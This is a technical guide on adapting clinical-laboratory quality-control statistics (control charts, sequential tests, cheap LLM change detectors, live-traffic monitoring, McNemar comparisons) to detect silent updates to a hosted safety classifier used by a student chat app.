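### Control charts and the Westgard rules

A single comparison can miss a small change that persists. Laboratories plot each control result on a chart against its target and apply the Westgard rules, named after the clinical chemist James Westgard. The names give the number of results and the number of SDs:

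- 1-3s: one result is more than 3 SDs from its target.
- 2-2s: two results in a row are more than 2 SDs from the target on the same side.
- R-4s: in the same run, one control is more than 2 SDs above its target and another is more than 2 SDs below.
- 4-1s: four results in a row are more than 1 SD from the target on the same side.

The chat app has two controls, the average score of the messages near 0.50 and that of the messages near 0.80. Their targets are 0.500 and 0.800, and both have an SD of 0.005. Here are eleven days of invented results:

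| Day | Messages near 0.50 | SDs from target | Messages near 0.80 | SDs from target | Rule newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | +0.4 | 0.797 | −0.6 | |
| 2 | 0.494 | −1.2 | 0.803 | +0.6 | |
| 3 | 0.511 | +2.2 | 0.788 | −2.4 | R-4s |
| 4 | 0.499 | −0.2 | 0.801 | +0.2 | |
| 5 | 0.493 | −1.4 | 0.798 | −0.4 | |
| 6 | 0.494 | −1.2 | 0.802 | +0.4 | |
| 7 | 0.492 | −1.6 | 0.799 | −0.2 | |
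| 8 | 0.493 | −1.4 | 0.801 | +0.2 | 4-1s |
| 9 | 0.489 | −2.2 | 0.797 | −0.6 | |
| 10 | 0.488 | −2.4 | 0.796 | −0.8 | 2-2s |
| 11 | 0.483 | −3.4 | 0.798 | −0.4 | 1-3s |

In a laboratory, breaking the R-4s rule usually means the method has become less precise. For a classifier, the result on day 3 could also mean the provider has compressed the score scale. The next day's results are normal, so the day 3 result was probably noise.

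The slow decline from day 5 could come from a gradual rollout. Reagents deteriorate gradually, but a new model normally replaces the old one all at once. If the new model scored these messages 0.03 lower, a full switch would drop the average by 6 SDs and break the 1-3s rule on the first day. With only a quarter of requests going to the new model, the average would fall by 0.0075, or 1.5 SDs. The company can check by sending one message 20 times in an hour. If the scores fall into two clusters, two versions are probably running side by side.

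Giannoli and colleagues also describe a chart that reacts earlier to small shifts, the exponentially weighted moving average. Each day's plotted value mixes the new result with the previous plotted value. With a weight of 0.2 on the new result, the formula is

today's value = 0.2 × today's result + 0.8 × yesterday's value

Averaging makes this value steadier than the daily results. Its SD is about 0.0017, so the 3-SD lower limit for the messages near 0.50 is 0.495. The average starts at 0.500 and falls below that limit on day 9, to 0.4948, two days before the series breaks the 1-3s rule.

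After an alarm, the company may repeat the panel once and must keep both results. Zhu and Zhang rule out repeating it until it passes, because that means choosing results by whether they pass. If the repeat is normal and nothing else has changed, Giannoli and colleagues advise including the abnormal first result when recalculating the SD, since it was part of the method's ordinary variation. Leaving out every such result would make the limits too narrow.

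### Too many alarms

Giannoli and colleagues want control rules to detect a real error more than 90% of the time and to reject fewer than 5% of sound runs. The 1-3s rule alone gives a false alarm for about 3 results in 1,000, or roughly once a year on a single daily chart. The company needs a chart for each of four categories in each of three languages, and those 12 charts would produce about 12 false alarms a year. Adding the 2-2s and 4-1s rules would raise that to about 20. If the company instead ran a significance test at the 5% level on every chart each day, it would have at least one false alarm on 46% of days.

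Merging all the categories into one chart would reduce the number of alarms but hide problems in small categories. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) tested several versions of language models and found that tests targeted at particular risks could reveal regressions that overall metrics missed.

A better option is to keep the charts separate and combine their evidence. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the Cauchy combination test for this. It starts from each chart's *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. It then calculates

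*T* = the average of tan(π × (0.5 − *p*)) over all charts

combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

Suppose the self-harm chart for Portuguese has a *p*-value of 0.0005 and the other eleven charts each have a *p*-value of 0.5. The combined *p*-value is 0.006, so the other charts don't mask the one strong signal. The plain average of the twelve would be 0.46.

This still doesn't prevent false alarms from accumulating when the test is run every day. *Using sequential drift detection to test the API economy* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2021) explains that an ordinary test's false-alarm rate no longer holds when the test is applied repeatedly to incoming data. At the 5% level, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

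A sequential test controls the false-alarm rate over the whole period, however often the company checks the results. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from bets. Suppose the company starts with 1 unit of money. Each time the decision on a harmful message changes, it bets half its money that the message gained a flag. A win multiplies its money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the classifier hasn't changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so on average the money stays the same. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every bet and raise the alarm if it reaches 20 units.

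The 18 gains and 2 losses after Tuteliq's new release would leave the company with 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5² units, or about 369. The 2 gains and 4 losses between identical runs would leave it with 0.14.

The calculation assumes that messages change independently. The chat app's scores tend to rise and fall together, so its operator should place only one bet per replay, on the overall direction. It should also compare each replay with a stored run that it hasn't used before. If the operator bet on lost flags, it would need eight successful bets in a row to reach 20. That is too slow for a large change, which the 1-3s rule would catch on the first day, but it suits small changes that persist.

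Richter and colleagues use a more elaborate betting strategy, in which a small neural network learns from earlier results how to bet. They removed the safety training from three language models in stages and used Perspective to score the toxicity of the output. With up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It raised false alarms less than 5% of the time for all three unchanged models. A deployer can also set the test to ignore differences below a chosen size.

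Ackerman and colleagues describe a sequential test for counts in categories, which could suit a service that returns severity levels instead of fine-grained scores. It compares how well two descriptions fit the data, one based on the old frequencies and one updated with new observations. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises an alarm when the updated description fits 100 times better. The test uses the entire history, so it reacts more slowly to a change that comes after months of stability. The betting test has a similar weakness because money lost in quiet months has to be won back. The company can restart the test every quarter, but this allows up to 0.2 false alarms a year on each chart.

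### Cheap change detectors for language models

Researchers have developed much cheaper tests for services that provide language models. These tests are relevant to deployers that use a language model as a judge, for example by giving it their policy and asking whether a message breaks it. Some of the ideas also work for ordinary classifiers.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these logarithms. Since the numbers fluctuate, they repeat the request and compare the average for each token between two batches. They judge the difference with a permutation test, which pools the two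 batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split produces a difference at least as large as the one observed.

On 290 slightly altered versions of five models, the single-letter method had an AUROC of 0.915, where 0.5 would mean it couldn't tell altered models from unaltered ones. A test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the single-letter method and $332 with the algebra questions. The single-letter method could even detect some models that had received one extra training step on a single example.

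Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of the earlier suspected changes the researchers asked about. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

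A rate of about one change a year supports such a strict limit. If safety classifiers changed equally often, the 1-3s rule would produce about 12 false alarms for each real change across the chat app's twelve charts. Classifiers could well change at a different rate. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested, before language models became widespread.

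Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most probable. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable token, so most prompts get the same answer every time. A border input gets different answers because tiny variations in the computation break the tie. If someone alters the model even slightly, one token usually becomes clearly more probable than the others and the answer stops varying.

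B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every check. Three matching answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, since a prompt with two equally likely answers gives them a quarter of the time. But all five prompts would do this by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

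The researchers searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. In an earlier experiment, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model. On altered models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also needed only text cost $67 and reached 0.88.

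Border inputs are specific to a model, so after a real change the deployer may have to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by using the same ordinary-language prompts for every model. The monitor also uses a sequential test like the betting test.

Miao and colleagues address a related problem, in which a relay (a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models) can save money by substituting a cheaper model. They ask five simple questions, such as picking from a list of numbers, because models differ in which answers they give most often. They ask each question 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 earlier answers from a trusted source, using a chi-squared test for each question and the Cauchy combination for the overall verdict. For the four models in their cost analysis, these 250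 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The relay test also raises alarms when only the model's settings change. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time under changes such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A deployer that tests its judge with the judge's instructions in place therefore has to collect a new baseline after editing them.

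| Test | Cost | Use with a classifier that returns scores | Use with a language model as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year, hourly | The same comparison works on the scores | Only if the service returns log probabilities |
| B3IT | $2.20 a year, hourly | Messages close to a cut-off can do the same job | Only if the model has border inputs |
| Relay-auditing test | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | None, because the classifier can't answer questions | Yes, with a new baseline after changes to the instructions |

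The permutation test is the most useful of these ideas for the chat app. A classifier's scores are already fine-grained numbers, so the company can send one message 24 times today, compare the scores with 24 from last week, and detect a shift far too small to move a message across a threshold. For services that return only flags, messages close to the provider's cut-off resemble border inputs. Donoher's prompt, which Azure's filter blocked only some of the time, would have been a good message of this kind.

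But these tests detect a change without showing whether it made the filter worse. The reply to the letter "x" can change in much the same way whether an update leaves every threat's score as it was or ruins the self-harm category. The tests can also miss a change outside the model, such as a new cut-off for flags. The company can run a cheap test every hour as a trigger, but it needs its labelled reference set, which must be commutable with real traffic, to measure the effect on recall.

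### How often to replay

The replay interval should depend on how much harm can happen between replays. If the chat app's recall falls from 90% to 80%, the classifier misses 100 harmful messages a day instead of 50. Up to 350 additional harmful messages can then reach students before the company notices if it replays weekly, or up to 50 if it replays daily.

These figures assume that the first replay after the change detects it. If each replay detects it with probability *p*, and there are *D* days between replays, the average number of additional misses is

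50 × *D* × (1/2 + (1 − *p*)/*p*)

The 1/2 is there because, on average, a change happens halfway between two replays. The other term is the average number of replays that fail to detect the change.

| Replay | Chance of detecting the change each time | Average additional misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 100% | 175 |
| Weekly | 90% | 214 |
| Daily | 90% | 31 |
| Daily | 50% | 75 |

A daily panel that catches the change only half the time is therefore better than a perfect weekly test. Its 400 messages add just 0.4% to the app's traffic. The panel loses this advantage if it contains no messages of the kind the update affected, because *p* is then zero however often the company repeats it. The weekly replay of all 5,500 messages guards against this.

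The company can also replay some categories more often than others. If recall for self-harm fell from 90% to 40%, the classifier would miss 25 more of those messages a day, and a week's delay in noticing could be disastrous. Replaying 50 self-harm messages every hour would add 1,200 requests a day, which is still few compared with 100,000. A weekly check may be enough for mild insults.

Laboratories choose the frequency of their controls in a similar way. Giannoli and colleagues tell them to consider how serious an error would be, how soon doctors will act on the results, and whether the sample can be tested again. A laboratory can sometimes hold back its results until the next control passes, but the chat app can't hold back students' messages for a day, and rescoring a threat later doesn't help a student who has already read it. This is a reason to replay the reference set more often than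 a laboratory with the same error rate would run its controls.

Short faults are also easy to miss. OpenAI's faulty scores in September 2023 lasted about 20 hours by the shorter estimate. A weekly replay would have had a 12% chance of falling within that period, and a daily replay an 83% chance. Replaying at the same quiet hour every night would miss problems that occur only under heavy load, so the company should vary the time of day.

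## Monitoring live traffic for a change

Between replays, the student chat app receives 100,000 scores a day for ordinary messages, and a change in the classifier can show up in those scores too. Laboratories use patients' results in the same way, a method called patient-based quality control. Software summarises the results as they leave the analyser, using a moving average, a median, or the share that count as positive, and raises an alarm when the summary moves outside its usual range. One patient's result reveals little about the analyser, but the median of several hundred barely changes from day to day unless the patients or the method change. The results cost nothing extra, and commutability isn't a problem because they come from real samples.

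At the Nanjing hospital, where both controls passed on an untested reagent lot, the daily median creatinine had stayed between 61 and 70 µmol/L for a month. On the day of the mistake it was 102. Chen and colleagues calculated these medians after the staff had caught the error, but a chart of them would also have shown it.

*Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faulty batch of reagent for thyroid antibodies that a Beijing hospital used in 2024. The batch had passed the hospital's twice-daily controls and a comparison on ten patient samples, but the share of positive results rose. Among patients, that share had averaged 30%, with alarm limits at 21% and 38%. It rose to 46% in June and 61% in July. Among people having routine health checks, most of them apparently healthy, it rose from 11% to 30% and then to 53%. Thyroid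 disease was unlikely to have surged in both groups at once, so the test was probably at fault. The batch contained tiny clots, and its vials differed from one another. The laboratory recalled its reports and retested. It analysed the positive rates retrospectively, but a daily alarm on them could have gone off in June.

### How many results pass before an alarm

Patient-based methods take time to detect a shift because it has to stand out from the differences between patients. Lim, Badrick and Loh (2020), in *Patient-based quality control for glucometers*, measured this delay using ten months of results from one hospital ward's glucose meter. They kept a running count of how many of the latest 200 to 400 results were above 6.2 mmol/L, and an alarm went off when this count reached the highest or lowest value it had taken in the original data. They then added an error of 0.5 mmol/L to all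 results from various points onwards. The method always detected the error, but typically only after 600 to 700 results, or about two weeks for a meter that does 40 to 50 tests a day.

A moving average did worse on small errors and better on large ones. It caught an error of +0.3 mmol/L only 69% of the time, typically after 1,718 results, while the moving sum always caught it, after 992. For an error of −1.5 mmol/L, the moving average needed 119 results and the moving sum 197. (The researchers hadn't tuned the moving average as carefully.)

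The method's performance depended heavily on the cut-off. The most common glucose result was 6.7 mmol/L, so even a small shift moved many results across a cut-off of 6.2. With a cut-off of 8.3 and a block of 200 results, the method took 2,287 results to detect the error of 0.5 and missed it in 6.5% of the runs. With a cut-off of 5.0, the delay was only 466 results, but 4% of the results in the unaltered data triggered a false alarm.

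The same researchers calculated that a low-glucose control sample with sensible limits would catch the error of 0.5 at its first check, if the control behaved like blood. Similarly, replaying a good reference set detects small changes much faster than live monitoring does. Live monitoring is useful for detecting changes that the reference set misses and large changes that occur between replays.

He, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A study of the moving rate of positive results*, worked with a laboratory that ran about ten tests a day for procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection. They tracked the share of positives among the latest ten results. With a cut-off of 0.07 ng/ml, they detected a simulated rise of 0.06 ng/ml within ten results. Detection was this fast because the lowest value in the data was 0.02, so adding 0.06 to every result lifted them all above the cut-off, and ten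 positives out of ten triggered the alarm. A real fault would rarely move every result by the same amount.

That cut-off couldn't detect falls, because the lower limit was below zero positives. To detect falls, He and colleagues needed a cut-off of 0.03, which 81% of normal results exceeded, and even then they could reliably detect only falls of 0.4 or more. The chat app has enough messages to use a much larger window, in which a single cut-off can detect both rises and falls.

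A more recent comparison found much shorter delays. In *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted errors of 10% to 90% into the results of six thyroid and clotting tests. The exponentially weighted moving average detected the errors after a median of 0 to 7 results, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of unaffected results. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, which varies a lot between patients, it needed 5 to 7 results. A plain moving average and a moving quantile (a chosen percentile of recent results, such as the median) needed 30 to 40.

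The reported delay of zero is too short because the researchers dated each alarm to the first of several consecutive results outside the limits. The weighted average required five such results, so a laboratory would have had to wait about four results longer. The researchers also chose each method's settings using a score that put a weight of 0.999 on avoiding false alarms and only 0.0005 on detecting errors. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, the two slower methods scored slightly better than the weighted average, although their sensitivity was about 55%, compared with 77% for the weighted average. A deployer that tuned its alarms this way could also get a chart that rarely raises an alarm when the filter misses threats.

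### Why over-blocking shows up first

Deployers have little official guidance on adapting these methods. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reports repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. The basic arithmetic is simple, though. A flag is the chat app's version of a positive result, and on an average day the app flags 1,445 messages. If flags occur independently, chance alone makes that number vary with an SD of √1,445, or 38. Compared with this counting noise, two bad updates look very different:

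| Update | Change in daily flags | SDs of counting noise |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate doubles from 1% to 2% | +995 | 26 |
| Recall falls from 90% to 80% | −50 | 1.3 |

The company could notice the first update within an hour, because it adds 41 flags to an hourly average of 60, an increase of more than 5 standard deviations. The second update is very hard to notice, because chance alone produces a drop that large about one day in ten. The updates differ so much because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate therefore adds 995 flags a day, while a ten-point drop in recall removes only 50.

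Daily flag counts also vary more than counting noise alone would cause, because of exams, holidays and arguments that spread through a school. Suppose the daily count has an SD of 80 even after the company adjusts for the day of the week. The doubled false-positive rate would still raise the count by 12 SDs, but the lost recall would lower it by only 0.6 SDs. If the daily swings were independent, the company would have to average 23 days of flags before the drop reached 3 SDs of that average. By then, 1,150 more harmful messages would have reached students.

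Even a clear drop in flags wouldn't identify the cause, because the count would also fall by 50 if students sent 444 harmful messages a day instead of 500. An update could also lower recall to 80% and raise the false-positive rate to 1.05%, which would leave the total at 1,445. Monitoring flag rates therefore detects over-blocking far sooner than missed harm, and a steady rate is not evidence that the classifier still catches what it used to.

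Separate charts for each category help somewhat. If recall for self-harm fell from 90% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the total would fall by 25 flags, or 0.7 SDs. On a separate self-harm chart, the same drop would be 2.1 SDs if the category normally has 145 flags, including 100 false ones.

Laboratories have also tried splitting their data, because kidney patients' creatinine results vary so much that they can hide a small error. In *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program Integrating K-Means Department Stratification*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept only the 124 hospital departments with low average creatinine. With an artificial error of 5.28 µmol/L, this raised the share of affected results that set off an alarm from 6.8% to 15.6%. With different control limits, the share was only 5.3%, so the benefit depended heavily on the choice of limits.

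The company should also chart the scores themselves. As with the glucose meter, the best cut-off for detecting a small shift lies where most of the scores are, far below 0.50. Suppose 40% of messages normally score above 0.03, with counting noise of about 155 messages a day. If an update raises all the scores slightly and the share becomes 43%, that is 3,000 more messages, or 19 SDs, while the number of flags may barely change. The chart can show that the provider has released a new version, but not whether that version misses threats, and it won't change if an update affects only threats.

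### Finding missed harm

The direct way to find missed harm is to label a random sample of the messages that the classifier let through. Normally 50 of the 98,555 allowed messages are harmful, or 0.05%. After recall falls to 80%, there are 100, or 0.1%. At that prevalence, a sample of 1,000 contains one harmful message on average and none at all 37% of the time. To estimate a share of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the company needs

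1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005² ≈ 15,400 messages

At ten seconds each, labelling them takes 43 hours. Pinterest has a language model label its daily samples, which cuts the cost by more than a factor of ten, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. But they also show that tiny labelling errors matter when harm is this rare. If the labeller has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

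measured share = *r* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

If *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, a true share of 0.1% is measured as 0.19%, and about half of the messages the model marks as harmful are harmless. A true share of 0.05% is measured as 0.145%, so if missed harm doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, the measured figure would rise by less than a third. The company can solve the equation for the true share if it knows *r* and *f* precisely, but it's simpler to have people check every message the model marks as harmful, which would be about 29 of the 15,400.

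A language model that labels messages may also change without notice. After an alarm, Pinterest relabels the same sampled items and has experts check the positives that most influence the estimate before concluding that harm has really risen.

The company can find more missed harm per label by sampling from the scores where misses are most common. In the sample it used to build its reference set, 40 of the 50 missed messages scored between 0.20 and 0.50, a band with only 2,555 messages. Its reviewers can handle 2,000 messages a day and normally get 1,445, so they have time to label another 500 from this band. They would normally find about 8 harmful ones, or about 17 if the newly missed messages also fall in the band. But the scores come from the classifier that may have changed. An update that lowered the scores of threats to 0.05 would move them out of the band, so some of the sample should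 come from the lowest scores.

A second classifier avoids this dependence. Wei and colleagues used a similar method with two analysers that shared a stream of patients, dividing one's average by the other's so that differences between patients largely cancelled out. For the error of 5.28 µmol/L, this raised the share of affected results with an alarm to 28.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 6.0% to 11.6% of unaffected results. With an error twice as large, false alarms reached 28% to 32%, partly because the averages took time to recover after each error. The chat app can do better than the hospital because it can send the same message to both classifiers.

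Suppose the company runs a second, openly available classifier on its own server, where nobody can update it silently. The company sets a strict threshold, so this classifier flags half of the harmful messages and 0.05% of the harmless ones. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second flags 25 of the 50 harmful messages that the first misses each day, along with about 50 harmless ones. Reviewers can label those 75 messages in 15 minutes. After the update, they would find 50 harmful messages a day instead of 25, an increase of 5 SDs. In practice, two classifiers often miss the same coded insults. If the second caught only a fifth of the first's misses, the daily count would rise from 10 to 20, which is still an increase of 3.2 SDs.

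User reports take less work to collect but are less complete. Dobi and colleagues found that they correlate only weakly with measured prevalence, since many harms go unreported and some users don't report content they were looking for. A student who writes about suicide is unlikely to report the message, and the friend who receives it may not want to either. Appeals mostly come from students whose messages the app has blocked, so a rise in successful appeals points to over-blocking. Appeals help detect missed harm only if students can also contest a decision to leave a message up.

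The following table compares these signals when recall falls from 90% to 80%, assuming students report one in ten missed messages. The standard deviations include only counting noise.

| Daily count | Normally | After the update | Change in SDs | Extra messages to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 1,445 | 1,395 | 1.3 | none |
| Flags that reviewers confirm as harmful | 450 | 400 | 2.4 | none |
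| Harmful messages among 500 random allowed ones | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Harmful messages among 500 scoring 0.20 to 0.50 | 8 | 17 | 3.4 | 500 |
| Harmful messages that only the second classifier flags | 25 | 50 | 5.0 | 75 to 100 |
| Correct user reports | 5 | 10 | 2.2 | the reports |

Counting confirmed flags takes little extra work, since the reviewers already look at every flagged message. The count is more informative alongside a count of misses. If students send more harmful messages and recall stays the same, both counts rise. If recall falls, confirmed flags fall and misses rise.

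Researchers have also tried to detect missed harm without labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small models to estimate from a classifier's internal state how likely each verdict is to be wrong, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. A rise in estimated errors among the "safe" verdicts can set off an alarm even if the classifier blocks no more than before. They added ten new categories of material, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3, a classifier that anyone can download. The method detected all ten, but typically only when the new material made up 11.5% of the traffic. In the chat app, that would be 11,500 messages a day, compared with the 500 harmful messages that students normally send. A deployer also can't read the internal state of a hosted classifier, although it could use the method on a second classifier that it runs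 itself.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Watching the classifier's average confidence instead could be badly misleading, because a failing classifier may not become less confident. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a design with this risk in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. A language model turns each comment into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and a small classifier learns to recognise toxic comments from those numbers. If someone updates the language model but not the classifier, the numbers change and the classifier may misread them.

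In a simulation of such updates, distorting the embeddings reduced the classifier's AUROC from at least 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

Sahoo and colleagues didn't test a real model update. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently and that the size of real changes is unknown. Their distortion also seems much larger than they describe. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with rotating the embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise applies that amount to each of 896 dimensions. The total noise is then about 60% of the embedding's length, which rotates it by around 30 degrees. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that small updates break classifiers.

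It does show that a classifier can stay confident while it fails. The researchers conclude that monitoring average confidence won't reliably detect this, which is probably too pessimistic for a product with heavy traffic. Averaged over 100,000 messages a day, confidence should be steady enough for a drop of 0.12 to set off an alarm immediately. The greater danger is that someone sees the new average of 0.73, decides that the classifier is only a little less sure than before, and leaves it running without checking its answers against labels, the only way to find out that half of them are wrong.

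### Did the messages change, or the classifier?

Most alarms on live data come from something other than a fault in the system being monitored. In *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control*, Lukić and Ignjatović (2021) ran moving averages for six months in a small Belgrade laboratory and got 17 alarms from 73,059 results. Eleven came from the patients or their samples, such as one patient's extremely high cholesterol, and four had no identifiable cause. Only two came from the analyser, whose sodium measurements had drifted even though the control samples had passed both times.

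The laboratory excluded some patients with known extreme values from later averages. The chat app can similarly cap the flags it counts per account each day. Without a cap, one student who pastes the same insult 300 times would raise the total by almost 4 standard deviations.

If patients' results didn't explain an alarm, the laboratory retested three stored samples from the previous working day. A difference of more than 2 SDs in any of them meant that the analyser had shifted. A deployer can do the same by pairing every alarm with an immediate replay. Together with the scheduled replays, this gives four combinations:

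| Live traffic | Replay | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The provider changed the classifier | Replay the full labelled set to see whether recall or false positives moved |
| Changed | Unchanged | The messages changed, the app's own code changed, or the reference set doesn't respond to an update as real messages do | Resend live messages from before the alarm |
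| Unchanged | Changed | An update lowered recall or affected a rare category, or a change in the messages hid its effect | Replay the full labelled set by category |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing changed, or an update affected content that is rare in traffic and missing from the set | Continue labelling allowed messages |

The second combination is the easiest to misread. The Nanjing results fitted this pattern, but the cause was the reagent rather than the patients. The company should therefore resend a few hundred live messages from the week before the alarm, as in the commutability test. If their scores have moved, the classifier has changed and the reference set didn't detect it. If they haven't, the company should also send the messages through the app's own code. If the two routes give different scores, the fault is in the app, perhaps because a new release cuts off long messages.

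A simultaneous change in several unrelated groups of live traffic is reason to suspect the classifier, even before the replay finishes. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) used Perspective to estimate each week how many comments about the news were toxic. In May 2022, the estimates based on raw scores dropped at the same time on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube because Perspective had started giving many comments much lower scores. That change may account for part of the fall that Pozzobon and colleagues measured the following year.

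Wu and Resnick had human labels for about 3,500 older comments, so they could work out what a given score meant under each version of Perspective and correct for the difference. After the correction, one of their methods estimated about the same level of toxicity before and after the change. Another, which assumed that the score distributions of toxic and harmless comments each stay the same over time, still showed a sharp fall. A deployer that corrects its scores after an update can therefore still get the trend wrong if it picks the wrong assumption.

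Scheduled replays are worth keeping even when live traffic looks normal, because a loss of recall may never set off a traffic alarm (the third combination). *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* (2022), by Lukić and Ignjatović, describes a similar arrangement in their own laboratory. For six of ten tests, a moving average could replace the end-of-day control sample. The other four needed both, and all ten kept their start-of-day controls.

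## Comparing the new classifier with the old and resetting thresholds

A laboratory that changes reagent lots usually has both the old and new lots for a while, so it can test the same samples with each. Beaumont's *Reagent Lot-to-Lot Verification*, a procedure for a group of American hospitals, requires this for all but the simplest tests, before or when the new lot goes into service. For a yes-or-no test, staff retest at least one known positive and one known negative sample, and sometimes a weakly positive one too.

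After a silent update, a deployer usually has only the old version's stored scores to compare with the new ones. If the deployer has changed its threshold since storing those scores, it should first recalculate the old decisions at the current threshold so that it doesn't mistake the effects of its own change for effects of the update.

### Counting the messages that changed

After an alarm, the student chat app's operator replays its 500 harmful messages. The old version flagged 450 of them and the new one flags 400, so recall has fallen from 90% to 80%. Matching the results message by message gives more detail:

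| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Old version missed | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The new version misses 60 messages that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. The other 430 got the same decision twice, so they can't favour either version. McNemar's test measures how far the other 70 depart from an even split:

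χ² = (newly missed − newly caught)² / (newly missed + newly caught) = (60 − 10)² / 70 = 35.7

If the two versions were equally good, this value would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons and 35.7 in about two in a billion, so the new classifier is worse than the old one.

Testing both versions on the same messages also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. The 95% margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the true drop is probably between 6.8 and 13.2 points. If the company had tested each version on a different 500 messages, the margin would have been 4.4 points.

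McNemar's test compares the new version with the old one, so it doesn't show whether the new version meets the company's 85% minimum. That depends on the new version's recall alone, which was 80% (400 of 500 messages). The 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%, entirely below the minimum. The count of 400 is also far below 435, the highest count at which the company had decided to reject a version.

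Wrong labels could explain part of the drop, so before acting, staff should reread the 70 messages whose results changed, without knowing whether each was newly caught or newly missed. If 15 of the newly missed messages turned out to be harmless, the old version's recall would be 89.7% (435 of 485) and the new version's would be 82.5%, still below the limit.

### Smaller test sets

Suppose the company had only 100 harmful messages, with 12 newly missed and 2 newly caught. The χ² formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few items change. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares classifiers in this way, switches to exact probabilities below 20 changed items. The calculation is the same as for 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

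2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The company can still be fairly sure that the classifier got worse. But the interval for the new recall now runs from 72% to 88%, which includes the 85% limit, so the company needs more messages before it can say whether the new version is acceptable. With 20 harmful messages, the minimum number of positive samples that APHL cites for yes-or-no laboratory tests, the same fall in recall could consist of two newly missed messages, which would give an exact *p*-value of 0.5.

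Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test is too cautious. They calculated how often each version of the test would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test did so only 2.0% of the time on average, so it has less power to detect real changes. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For a split of 12 and 2, it gives a *p*-value of 0.007 instead of 0.013. A deployer has good reason to prefer it if an unnoticed drop in recall would do more harm than an unnecessary second look.

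### A clear change may not matter

A change with the same *p*-value can be one that the company should accept. Suppose that, of the 5,000 harmless messages, the new version flags 12 that the old one cleared and clears 2 that the old one flagged. The *p*-value is again 0.013, but the false-positive rate has risen only from 1% to 1.2%. The reviewers can handle the extra false flags, about 200 a day, and the 60 false positives among the 5,000 messages are below the 64 at which the company would reject the version.

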